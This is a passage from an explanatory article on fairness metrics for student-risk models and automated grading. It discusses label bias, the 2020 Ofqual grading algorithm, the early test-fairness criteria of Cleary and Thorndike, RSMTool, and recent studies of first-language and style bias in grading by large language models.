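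This shows that the label is predictable, but biased early grades can predict a biased final average very well. The "what you see is what you get" worldview rests on a stronger claim, that the label matches the construct. Dunkelau and Duong describe the construct as containing the grade a student should have received without discrimination. If staff mark one group down, the recorded grade is not that grade, and the worldview fails by their definition.

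They also argue that unequal resources make educational gaps likely, and that a metric has to deal with the world as it is. These are good reasons to doubt that all groups have learned equally, but not to think that the records measure the difference accurately.

The argument for taking these records as the truth is stronger when the label stands for the event itself, such as being refused a degree, rather than for ability. A student who is refused a degree enters the job market without one, whether or not the marking was fair. If an early warning system exists to prevent that event, the college wants to predict what will be recorded, and equalised odds checks the right thing. Dunkelau and Duong restrict themselves to this use. The argument would not support a school that treats the same predictions as evidence of ability when it decides who is ready for an advanced course. Even in an early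 warning system, a label that mixes unfair marking with poor learning can lead a college to offer the wrong help, since tutoring does not correct biased marking. Partly for this reason, Dunkelau and Duong accept that equalised odds could narrow the gap between groups but not close it.

### Which metrics can widen a gap

The claim that the worldview determines the metric draws on theorems in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018). By the paper's definition, a model amplifies a disparity when the gap between groups is larger in its output than in the construct. An early warning system does this when the gap in the share of students flagged is larger than the gap in the share who really need help. A worldview supports a metric if the metric rules out every model that amplifies a disparity and accepts any model that is always right about the construct.

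| Metric | If the groups are equal in the construct | If the records match the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | No amplification; a perfect model passes | No amplification; a perfect model fails |
| Equalised odds | Amplification possible | No amplification; a perfect model passes |
| Predictive parity | Amplification possible | Amplification possible |

The college from the earlier worked example shows where the results for equalised odds come from. Its model flagged 42% of group A and 31% of group B, with the same true positive rate (75%) and false positive rate (20%) in both. When those two rates are equal across groups, the gap in flags is

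$$(TPR - FPR)\,(p_A - p_B) = 0.55 \times 0.20 = 0.11$$

The first bracket cannot exceed 1, so the gap in flags cannot exceed the recorded gap in dropout. If the records are right, the 11-point gap in flags is smaller than the real gap of 20 points. If the two groups need help equally often, the real gap is zero, and the model's 11-point gap comes entirely from a fault in the records.

Demographic parity cannot amplify the gap between groups, because it requires flagging both at the same rate, but it reduces accuracy when the groups do differ. Yeom and Tschantz show that accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can then be at most 1 minus half the real gap, or 90% in this college. Predictive parity does not limit amplification, as with the earlier model that flagged every man and only a handful of women.

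Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is ever exactly true, so they add a scale between them, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. A model passes their "$\alpha$-disparity test" if its gap in flags is no larger than $\alpha$ times the recorded gap. In the college, the gap in flags is 11 points and the recorded gap is 20, so the model avoids amplifying bias only if at least 55% of the recorded gap is real. This minimum equals the model's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, as it does for any model that satisfies equalised odds. The better such a model predicts the label, the more of the recorded gap must be real for it to pass, and a perfect predictor passes only if the entire gap is real. $\alpha$ cannot be calculated from the records, and Dunkelau and Duong think it would have to come from social research and public debate.

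These theorems cover one kind of unfairness. Yeom and Tschantz give an example in which a model treats two groups identically on average, so it amplifies no disparity, but is right about everybody in one group and wrong about everybody in the other. Friedler and colleagues proved a guarantee under the "what you see is what you get" worldview for individual fairness, the rule that similar people get similar treatment, but not for equalised odds. A worldview rules out some metrics but does not identify a single best one. Amplification does most harm when a flag shuts students out of a course, because students already harmed by harsh marking then lose access to the course as well.

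### The case for ignoring the label

Verger, Fan and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, link the choice of metric to trust in the label in much the same way, but reach the opposite conclusion about education. They argue that success and dropout depend on circumstances that colleges do not record and on historical biases hidden throughout the data, so the label is not always a sound basis for judging fairness. They would keep equalised odds for cases where people trust the label, and otherwise favour independence, the family of criteria that includes demographic parity. Their own metric, MADD, compares the predicted probabilities that two groups receive, without using the label.

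Distrusting the label is not enough to justify requiring equal results across groups. A school also needs some reason to think that the groups are equal, or that it should treat them as equal. Friedler and colleagues point out that structural bias can exist alongside real differences, and that forcing equal results on groups that really differ discriminates against the group that does better on the construct. Suppose harsh marking inflated group A's dropout rate, and the true rates are 30% for A and 20% for B. The label is unreliable, but students in group A still need help at one and a half times the rate of students in group B. A college that flagged the same share of each group would have to miss some group A students who need help or flag group B students who are doing fine.

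Under the alternative reading of "we're all equal", decisions should disregard real differences that students did not choose. This reading suits admissions much better than student support. A university that disregards the effect of a bad school when it ranks applicants makes up for some of the harm, but an advising service that did the same would ignore one of the main reasons a student might need an adviser.

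Verger and colleagues compared their metric with ABROCA, which uses the label. They describe the two sets of results as complementary and report that their metric revealed biases that were not otherwise visible. It seems most useful for prompting someone to find out why a model gives two groups very different predictions. Yeom and Tschantz see all of these tests this way. They declined to publish an algorithm that removes amplification because it would treat the symptom and could produce a model that is unfair in another way.

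### Records that mislead without any prejudice

A label can mislead for reasons other than biased marking. If a student with good grades runs out of money and leaves, the college records that they did not finish, just as it would for a student who failed every exam. Yeom and Tschantz use a similar case, in which a university wants to admit students who will succeed but trains its model on graduation within six years because success is too vague to record.

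The effect on an audit can be large. In the worked example, the model flagged 30 of group A's 40 recorded dropouts and 15 of group B's 20. Suppose the 10 it missed in group A all left for lack of money, while all of group B's dropouts were struggling with the work. The model then caught all 30 group A students who needed a tutor but only 15 of the 20 in group B, and it missed all 10 students who needed a grant. Checked against the single dropout label, it still catches 75% in both groups and satisfies equalised odds. The college could avoid this by recording why students leave and auditing each kind of help against its own label.

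A successful flag causes a different problem, because a student who would have dropped out graduates instead, and the record then makes the flag look like a mistake. Suppose advisers persuade 10 of group A's 30 flagged future dropouts to stay, while their help makes no difference in group B. The same model with the same flags now produces these figures.

| | Group A, no help given | Group A, help works for 10 | Group B |
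|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dropouts flagged | 30 of 40 (75%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Other students flagged | 12 of 60 (20%) | 22 of 70 (31%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Flags that look right | 30 of 42 (71%) | 20 of 42 (48%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

The model used to satisfy equalised odds but now fails it because the advisers succeeded. It used to fail predictive parity but now satisfies it. If the college retrains the model on these records, the model will treat students like the 10 as low-risk and may stop flagging them.

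A "wrongly flagged" student is one who would have succeeded without help, but a college cannot observe whether a student it helped would have succeeded anyway. It can check the model on students from the years before the system existed, if the student body has not changed much. It can also compare students just above and just below the cutoff, as Perdomo and colleagues did in Wisconsin. A flag can also look correct because it caused the failure it predicted, for example by lowering teachers' expectations.

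In England in 2020, there were no exam results to check against because the government cancelled that summer's exams during the pandemic. These included A-levels, the school-leaving exams that universities use to choose students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to predict a grade for every student and to rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, its model did not use the predicted grades. It started from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. Small classes had too few past results for this, so the model relied wholly or partly on their teachers' predictions.

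When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. The share of top grades rose more at private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, than at state comprehensives. Four days later, after protests, the government let students keep their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

Nobody could have calculated equalised odds for these grades, because it needs a true outcome for every student and the students had not sat the exams. Ofqual tested its method on 2019's real results, but it had no teachers' rankings for that year and ranked the students by their exam marks instead, which removed one of the main sources of error from the test. Ofqual's equality checks compared the gaps between groups with those of earlier years. This is close to Yeom and Tschantz's test, with past results used in place of the construct. Such checks can show that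 gaps have not grown, but they could not protect an excellent student at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade. The replacement grades have since gone into the records like any others, so a researcher who trains a model on the 2020 cohort's grades is using teachers' and Ofqual's estimates as the truth.

### Choosing a metric by how the data arose

Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *What fairness metrics can really tell you*, criticise researchers in education for using popular metrics such as demographic parity without discussing the choice. Using theoretical examples, they argue that both the choice of metric and the response to any gap should depend on the process that generated the data, what the prediction is for, and what people believe is fair. In a workshop paper later that year, Cohausz and colleagues write of metrics of algorithmic bias instead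 of "fairness metrics", because fairness has more than one dimension.

The same gap in pass rates between men and women on a course could have different causes. If markers know the students' names and mark women down, the grades are faulty, and the remedy is anonymous marking. If more women than men have jobs that cut into study time, the grades may be accurate, and the gap is a reason to offer more support. Students also differ in their beliefs about fairness. Dunkelau and Duong cite one study whose findings fit equalised odds, and another in which students cared about how outcomes are distributed, a concern that demographic parity serves better.

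Perfectly accurate labels do not make equal error rates a sensible goal. Dunkelau and Duong list this objection, known as infra-marginality, among the limits of their proposal and credit it to Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel. Suppose a college knows every student's exact risk of dropping out and flags every student above 50%. In group E, 60 students have a risk of 80% and 40 have a risk of 10%. In group F, 30 have a risk of 60% and 70 have a risk of 10%.

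| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 60% | 30% |
| Future dropouts flagged | 48 of 52 (92%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Other students flagged | 12 of 48 (25%) | 12 of 75 (16%) |
| Flags that are right | 80% | 60% |

The college fails every parity metric, although it has estimated everyone's risk correctly and used one rule for all students. Using one threshold treats the students at it alike, but the error rates also depend on students further from it, and those students differ between the groups. To equalise the rates, the college would have to either flag about 51 students in group F whose risk is only 10%, so that it catches 92% of that group's future dropouts, or stop flagging about 13 students in group E whose risk is 80%.

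The objection is a strong argument against aiming for equal error rates, but a weaker excuse for unequal ones, because real colleges do not know students' exact risks. Group F's 70 students might all have scores of 10% because the college's records contain little useful information about them, and better data could show that some are in serious trouble. A gap in error rates is one of the few signs of this problem that an auditor would have.

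In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out when the best possible model would have equal error rates across groups. They define the best possible model as one that gives the true probability of the outcome given the information it has. They use causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, to describe how groups can differ. Their examples come from health, but the patterns carry over easily to a college. The table shows what is guaranteed for the best model that does not use a student's group.

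| Pattern | What it might mean in a college | Same score, same risk in each group? | Equal error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Groups have different grades, but the same grades mean the same risk | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | Groups have similar grades, but one runs out of money more often | No | No |
| Label shift | More students struggle in one group, but struggling looks the same in the records of both | No | Yes |
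| Presentation shift | Equally many struggle, but in one group they stop attending and in the other they attend and hand in nothing | No | No |

If the model uses a student's group, students with the same score have the same risk under all four patterns, but error rates may still differ between groups under any of them.

Dunkelau and Duong's argument has a serious problem. They claim that, once earlier grades are set, those grades explain the differences between groups in later results. That is covariate shift, or something very close to it, and under covariate shift the best available model generally has unequal error rates. A given score from that model does mean the same risk in each group, which is a form of calibration. Yeom and Tschantz's theorem that a perfect model satisfies equalised odds still holds, but by a perfect model they mean one that is right about every student, and no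 dropout model is.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest a way to check how much of a performance gap comes from differences between the groups' students. An auditor reweights the whole student population until its mix of grades matches group A's, then compares the model's performance on that population with its performance on group A. If the two agree, the mix of grades accounts for the gap. But under covariate shift, a model that ignores group will pass this check no matter how poor it is, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the model fits each group well.

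The researchers tried this on simulated data and on two prediction tasks from US census surveys. For predicting who has public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and differences in people's other characteristics did not generally explain the gaps in performance. Those differences explained more of the gaps in predicting who earns over $50,000. The researchers had no causal graph for either task, so a college could run the same check without one.

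The whole analysis assumes that outcomes were recorded without bias, so it cannot resolve the doubts about grading. Pfohl and colleagues do consider data that leave some people out. If inclusion depends only on students' grades or only on their group, the best model that uses group still works for the full population. If inclusion depends on the outcome together with either grades or group, that guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee may therefore fail for a college that deletes the records of students who withdraw before their first exams.

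### Removing whatever group membership influenced

Counterfactual fairness goes further than choosing a metric to suit the data, because it is meant to remove the influence of group membership from the predictions. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, tried it on four public data sets. These cover 20,798 US law students, students on an Open University course in Britain, and two sets of Portuguese secondary pupils, 395 in mathematics and 649 in Portuguese.

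A causal model already existed for the law school data. For the other datasets, Kim and Kim used an algorithm that infers the direction of cause and effect from patterns in the data, assuming that relationships are linear, and they dropped the weakest links. They then trained three versions of each prediction model. One used the sensitive attribute, one left it out, and the counterfactual version also left out every variable that the attribute affects, directly or indirectly, in the causal model. To compare the versions, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predictions, which is roughly how far one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's.

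| Data | Attribute | Attribute used | Attribute left out | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | Race, gender | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Open University | Disability | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Mathematics | Gender | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Portuguese | Gender | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The distances are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a row. For the school pupils, leaving out gender made little or no difference, while the counterfactual version cut the gap by more than four-fifths. On the Open University data, the counterfactual version had to exclude only disability and previous education, and it was hardly better than leaving out disability alone.

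The counterfactual version predicted the pupils' final grades much less accurately than the other versions. Its typical error in mathematics was about 4.2 marks out of 20, against roughly 1.7 to 2.3 for the others. In Portuguese it was 2.8 to 2.9 marks, against 1.2 to 1.5. Its squared error was three to six times as high, depending on the subject and the type of model. It lost much less accuracy on the Open University data.

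In the inferred causal model, gender affects study time and study time affects first-period grades, so the counterfactual version had to discard the grades from both earlier periods, along with study time and absences. Earlier grades are the best guide to a final grade for boys and girls alike, so discarding them explains the loss more simply than Kim and Kim's reading, that the models relied heavily on information related to gender. The loss supports Dunkelau and Duong's observation that earlier grades largely determine later ones, but it is not evidence that any of those grades were fair.

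Counterfactual fairness concerns each individual student, but Kim and Kim measure the distance between two groups' predictions, which is closer to demographic parity. A model with little information left will tend to give everyone similar predictions, which reduces that distance. The result also depends on causal links that an algorithm inferred from as few as 395 pupils. If the link from gender to study time is wrong, the model discarded its best information unnecessarily. Even if the link is right, a school still has to decide whether to disregard the higher marks a girl earned by studying longer.

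## What educational testing brings to AI grading

Test designers were arguing about unreliable records and conflicting definitions of fairness long before there were models to predict student dropout. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in federally funded education and by larger employers, and critics soon asked whether admissions and hiring tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. Between 1966 and 1976, researchers proposed most of the group fairness definitions that computer scientists rediscovered decades later, and a few that have no modern counterpart.

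### The first formal criteria

In 1968, T. Anne Cleary of Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test developer, published a criterion for test bias. It uses a regression line to predict a later result, such as college grades, from a test score. The test is biased for a group if a single line for all groups consistently predicts results that are too low or too high for that group. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to earn.

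Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses the scores. Under his criterion, the number of people selected from a group, divided by the number in that group who would succeed, must be the same for every group.

A test can easily pass Cleary's criterion but fail Thorndike's. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups take a college's admissions test with three possible scores.

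| Test score | Chance of succeeding, either group | Group M applicants | Group N applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 80% | 40 | 20 |

The three chances lie on one straight line, which is the same for both groups, so the test passes Cleary's criterion. If the college admits everyone who scored 80, group M gets 40 places for the 56 applicants who would succeed (4 + 20 + 32), a ratio of 71%. Group N gets 20 places for 44 such applicants (8 + 20 + 16), a ratio of 45%. Because the ratios differ, this use of the test fails Thorndike's criterion.

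| Criterion | Quantity compared | Group M | Group N | Holds? | Closest modern definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary (1968) | Chance of success at each score | 20%, 50%, 80% | 20%, 50%, 80% | Yes | Calibration |
| Thorndike (1971) | Places per applicant who would succeed | 71% | 45% | No | None |
| Cole (1973) | Applicants who would succeed and are admitted | 57% | 36% | No | Equal opportunity |
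| Linn (1973) | Admitted applicants who succeed | 80% | 80% | Yes | Predictive parity |

Linn described equal success rates among those admitted but did not advocate them as a requirement. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered Cole's condition together with its counterpart for people who would fail. The two conditions together make up equalised odds.

To satisfy Thorndike's definition, the college would have to give group N about 31 places. It would give the extra 11 to group N applicants who scored 60 and reject all 40 group M applicants with the same score. Thorndike was willing to use different cut-offs for different groups, and recognised that a definition based on individuals' predicted results would always conflict with one based on group totals.

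In 1971, Darlington related the criteria to one another by writing them all as correlations. Let $\rho_{AY}$ be the correlation between group and later success, $\rho_{RY}$ the correlation between test score and later success, and $\rho_{AR}$ the correlation between group and test score. Each criterion then requires a particular value of $\rho_{AR}$, which the last column gives for a test with $\rho_{AY}=0.2$ and $\rho_{RY}=0.5$.

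| Darlington's version | Condition | Required $\rho_{AR}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary) | $\rho_{AR} = \rho_{AY}/\rho_{RY}$ | 0.4 |
| 2 (Thorndike) | $\rho_{AR} = \rho_{AY}$ | 0.2 |
| 3 (resembles equalised odds) | $\rho_{AR} = \rho_{AY}\,\rho_{RY}$ | 0.1 |
| 4 (resembles demographic parity) | $\rho_{AR} = 0$ | 0 |

The first three definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group. The less accurately the test predicts success, the more they differ, with Cleary's definition allowing a larger gap in scores between groups and the third a smaller one. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the modern equivalents match these definitions exactly only when the variables follow a normal distribution.

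### Why the debate ended without a winner

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fair selection. Research on quantitative definitions of test fairness then almost stopped. The definitions conflicted, and several of the people who had proposed or studied them concluded that the choice between them could not be settled mathematically. Thorndike and Linn both wrote that it depends on values. Petersen and Novick thought group parity could end up legitimising the discrimination it was meant to correct. They proposed that an institution decide how much it values equal opportunity and then maximise the expected benefit. Looking back in 2001, Cole wrote that "there were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness."

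In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking each job applicant against others of the same ethnic group, which has much the same effect as setting a separate cut-off for each group. Congress banned the practice in 1991, but neither Congress nor the courts said clearly how to weigh group disadvantage against the treatment of individuals.

### Questions that are harder for one group

Test developers meanwhile turned to individual questions, which they could examine without predicting anyone's later success. Differential item functioning means that a question is harder for one group than for equally able members of another. A question is free of it if, at every level of ability $\theta$,

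$$P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, G=A) = P(\text{correct} \mid \theta, G=B)$$

A mathematics test might include the question "A bowler concedes 24 runs in 4 overs. How many runs is that per ball?" The answer is 1, but only a pupil who knows that an over in cricket has six balls can work it out. The construct here is mathematical skill, so the difficulty that cricket adds is construct-irrelevant.

Suppose 200 pupils take the test, which also has an ordinary question on fractions. Of the 100 who know cricket, 60 have low scores and 40 have high scores. Of the 100 who don't, 20 have low scores and 80 have high scores.

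| Question | Group | Low scorers correct | High scorers correct | Everyone correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | Know cricket | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Fractions | Do not | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Cricket | Know cricket | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Cricket | Do not | 20% | 70% | 60% |

Pupils of similar ability do equally well on the fractions question whichever group they are in. Its 20-point gap in average results comes entirely from the second group having more strong pupils. The cricket question has no gap in average results, but the second group scores 20 points lower on it at each ability level. A reviewer who looked only at averages would therefore suspect the fractions question and pass the cricket question.

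Differential item functioning is a reason to examine a question, but it does not prove the question unfair. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) give the example of an English test on which people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage. They consider that advantage acceptable because reading the alphabet is part of knowing English.

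The method can also miss bias that affects a whole test. Test developers usually have no independent measure of ability, so they match pupils by their total score on the same test. If every question depended on cricket, pupils who do not know the game would have total scores that were too low. The analysis would match them with weaker pupils, and no single question would stand out.

### Comparing machine scores with human scores

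An automated score can differ from a human grader's by half a point or by three points, so auditors compare average score differences instead of rates of correct and incorrect flags.

The most common measure is the standardised mean difference. The auditor rescales all the machine scores $S$ and all the human scores $H$ to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the difference within each group $g$:

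$$SMD_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\left(\frac{S_i-\bar{S}}{\sigma_S}-\frac{H_i-\bar{H}}{\sigma_H}\right)$$

By convention, a value above 0.1 or below −0.1 calls for investigation. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans Scoring Systems and the Risk of Bias* gives the same limit as an example and recommends checking each student group separately, because an overall figure can hide a group the machine scores inaccurately.

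Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, showed that this measure can raise a false alarm. They used 26,710 spoken answers from an English proficiency test, given by equal numbers of native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Human raters had scored each answer from 1 to 4. The study simulated a scoring machine that had no information about speakers' native languages by adding random noise to the human scores. The measure was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, both beyond the limit.

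The differences arose because the groups differed in ability. A noisy machine pulls scores towards the middle, and 41% of the German speakers' answers had the top mark, while 63% of the Japanese speakers' answers had a 1 or a 2. When the researchers used a sample in which every group had the same mix of human scores, the differences fell below 0.02. The original differences still matter to some extent, because the German speakers' average would drop from 3.35 to 3.16 if this machine replaced the raters. The remedy is to make the machine more accurate rather than to look for a fault in how it handles German accents.

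Loukina and colleagues therefore propose three separate measures, each based on the machine's error $S-H$.

- **Overall score accuracy** concerns whether the errors are equally large for every group. The auditor uses native language to predict the squared error.
- **Overall score difference** concerns whether the machine scores some group consistently higher or lower than human raters do. The auditor uses native language to predict the error itself.
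- **Conditional score difference** concerns whether the machine gives different scores to people with the same human score. The auditor predicts the error from the human score, then adds native language and sees how much the prediction improves.

Each measure is the percentage of variation that native language explains, so zero is best. The first two rows of the table come from simulations, and the others from a real speech-scoring engine. "None" means no statistically significant effect.

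| Scoring model | Correlation with human scores | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score plus noise | 0.83 | 0.3% | 5.8% | None |
| Home country and test country only | 0.44 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20.7% |
| Engine with all 77 features | 0.71 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| Separate model for each language | 0.72 | 0.3% | None | 13.5% |
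| Engine with 34 selected features | 0.67 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The second model scores people by geography and doesn't use what they said. It almost passes on overall score difference because it gives each group roughly its usual average. Only the conditional measure detects the problem. The last model keeps the features that vary least with native language among people with the same score. It halves the conditional difference but does worse on the other two measures.

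Conditional score difference, like equalised odds, compares people with the same recorded outcome. Loukina and colleagues left out the opposite comparison, whether the same machine score means the same proficiency in each group. That is close to Cleary's question. They did not expect equal average scores, because unequal schooling leads to real differences in proficiency.

The conditional measure also has a weakness, because it relies on human scores that contain errors. Compared with Spanish speakers who had the same human score, German speakers got 0.16 points more from the engine and Japanese speakers got 0.33 points less. Rater error may explain some of these differences. When two people marked the same answer, their scores correlated at only 0.66, and about 94% of answers had a single rater. Some people who received a 2 therefore deserved a 3, and this will be more common among German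 speakers, who are stronger on average, than among Japanese speakers. Even a perfect machine would then score German speakers higher than Japanese speakers with the same human score. The simulations could not reveal this effect, because the simulated machines that did well copied the human scores, including their errors.

### RSMTool

Researchers at ETS built these checks into RSMTool, an open-source Python program that Madnani and colleagues describe. It trains a scoring model from a set of measured features of each answer, such as grammar and length, and produces a report on the model's fairness. The report covers several things:

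- For each feature, it compares the average among people in different groups who have the same score. This is differential item functioning applied to the machine's inputs, and is called differential feature functioning.
- It calculates how much each feature contributes once the effect of length is removed, since good writers tend to write more but a long essay does not deserve a high mark for its length.
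- It gives agreement with human scores for each group, including the standardised mean difference.
- It can compare two versions of a model, so that a developer can check whether an update has changed any group's results.

A year later, Hutchinson and Mitchell wrote that they knew of no equivalent of differential item functioning in machine learning, and they recommended developing one. RSMTool's feature comparison is close to an equivalent, at least for scoring systems.

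RSMTool cannot determine whether a difference is unfair. Someone still has to judge whether the feature belongs to the construct, or whether the gap comes from a skill that the human raters noticed and the machine does not measure. The feature analysis works best for simple models with few features. A large language model works directly from the essay text and has no short list of features to inspect. RSMTool can still evaluate its scores, because the evaluation part of the program accepts predictions from any system.

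### When the human raters are biased

All of these measures treat the human score as correct, so, like equalised odds, they cannot detect a bias that the machine has copied from its raters. In a review of algorithmic bias in education for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee consider bias in the training labels the most worrying form of measurement bias, because better metrics and algorithms cannot remove it. Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that human scores probably contain error and possibly bias, but set this aside for simplicity.

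Defenders of automated scoring reply that a testing company can control its raters. For the speaking test, ETS monitored raters by having them score answers whose correct score it already knew, and it never let one rater score several answers by the same person. Madnani and colleagues add that human scores vary with fatigue, experience and the rater's own language background, while a machine scores an answer the same way every time.

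These methods deal with inconsistency among raters better than with prejudice. Averaging several raters' scores cancels out their individual quirks but leaves any bias they share, which a machine can then apply with perfect consistency. Expert review of each feature is more useful against prejudice, because experts can reject a feature that is unrelated to the construct being measured, however well it predicts human scores. Researchers can also test for bias without human scores by changing something irrelevant in an answer and checking whether the machine's score changes.

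### Language models as graders

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison with human scores. Gayed further trained Gemma 3, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, on 480 marked essays on two topics. The model then scored 12,100 essays on eight new topics from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays came from speakers of 11 languages, with 1,100 essays per language. The public records give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, and the model's score fell in that band 78% of the time.

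The model's agreement with human ratings was similar for every language, from 76% for Italian to 80% for Turkish, but its errors went in opposite directions. Among essays that humans rated the same, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points for essays rated low, 0.33 for those rated medium and 0.30 for those rated high. The model rated 51% of the low-rated essays by European-language speakers as medium, compared with 34% of those by East Asian-language speakers.

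The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain the gap. The training data included similar numbers of Korean and Spanish speakers (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers lower than average for their band and Spanish speakers higher. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The scores may depend on features of writing that come from the first language and have little to do with quality. Or the bands may be so wide that speakers of European languages write better than speakers of East Asian languages in the same band.

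The corpus figures give some support to the second explanation. The languages the model favoured most are very nearly those with the most essays in the high band. That band contains 61% of the German essays and 17% of the Japanese ones. A group with many strong writers will probably have more essays near the top of each band, so a fair grader would show the same pattern. However, bias that happened to favour the stronger groups would look similar, and telling the two apart would require the original half-point scores, which are not public.

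Gayed also describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who trained GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays from the same collection and tested it on 880 essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. The model graded all four groups more leniently than human raters did, German speakers most of all, and met ETS's reliability standards only for Spanish speakers. Those comparisons did not separate essays by proficiency, so the leniency could be due to a group's mix of abilities rather than its language.

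Scoring models can also widen a gap that exists in the human marks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, studied five questions from California's eighth-grade science test, each with about 200,000 short answers marked 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers and rarely got full marks. The researchers trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on a small sample. On every question, the gap between English learners and other pupils in the share with full marks was 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points wider in the model's scores than in the human ones. This is amplification in Yeom and Tschantz's sense, with human scores in place of the true construct.

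Wang and colleagues argue that the training data contain so few excellent answers by English learners that the model learns to associate full marks with fluent English. To correct this, they had GPT-4o rewrite excellent answers by other pupils in the style of English learners, and added 20 of the rewritten answers to the training data. The extra gap shrank on four questions and grew slightly on the fifth, and accuracy barely changed. The results varied so much between training runs that only some of the improvements were statistically significant. The method also assumes that language can be separated from content, which is reasonable for a science test but much less so for an essay.

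Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided relying on human marks by comparing different versions of the same answer. They wrote answers to 20 questions in each of mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made separate versions of each answer with grammar errors, informal language, and phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only content and ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

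| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama 3.3 | Points lost with Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties on essays were statistically significant. Outside essays, the only significant penalty was 0.4 points for non-native phrasing when Qwen graded mathematics, and programming marks hardly changed. This is probably because a correct program or equation is easy to recognise however the student words the explanation.

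The researchers wrote all the answers and variants themselves, and rewriting an argument in slang may make it less precise as well as less formal. Their "non-native" essays are also imitations, so the penalty for real students could be larger or smaller. Still, the result shows that a school can't assume a model will ignore style just because it was told to. Both models date from 2024, so a school would need to repeat the test on the model it uses.

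A model's scores can also depend on what it is told about a student. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical pieces of writing paired with descriptions of imaginary eighth-graders who differed in race, family income and type of school. The scores changed with the description, and also with the order of the requests in a conversation. A school can avoid much of this by leaving out personal details and grading each piece in a new conversation, but the penalties for style would remain because they come from the writing itself.

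### A different meaning of "fairness"

Some work on automated grading uses the word "fairness" without comparing groups. Grabowski (2026), in *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, studied paper exams at a German university on which students write each answer as a single capital letter in a table. AI models read the letters from 61 exams with 3,141 answers. Grabowski's main measure of fairness is the share of correct answers that the system marks wrong, because this error takes away marks the student earned. Grabowski treats the opposite error, giving marks for a wrong answer, as less harmful.

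The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read 97.6% of the letters correctly and marked 52 correct answers (2.2%) wrong. When Grabowski gave it the expected answers as a hint, that number fell to 14 (0.6%), but the number of wrong answers it marked as correct rose from 1 to 11. Under a sample grading scale, 3 of the 61 exams would have received a lower grade than they deserved, compared with 12 without the hint. Grabowski expects those three students to notice the error when they check their results and to complain.

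Equal opportunity compares this error rate between groups, while Grabowski tries to make it small for everyone. The overall rate can be low even when the gap between groups is large. The 14 errors fell on only 8 exams, and an earlier letter-reading system had failed on cursive letters and on European forms such as a hooked G, so handwriting habits learned at school can affect the result. Grabowski removed names and student numbers from the exams and reports nothing about the students' backgrounds, so it is not possible to tell whether the errors fell mostly on students who learned to write in another country.

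## ABROCA and MADD, two metrics for student models

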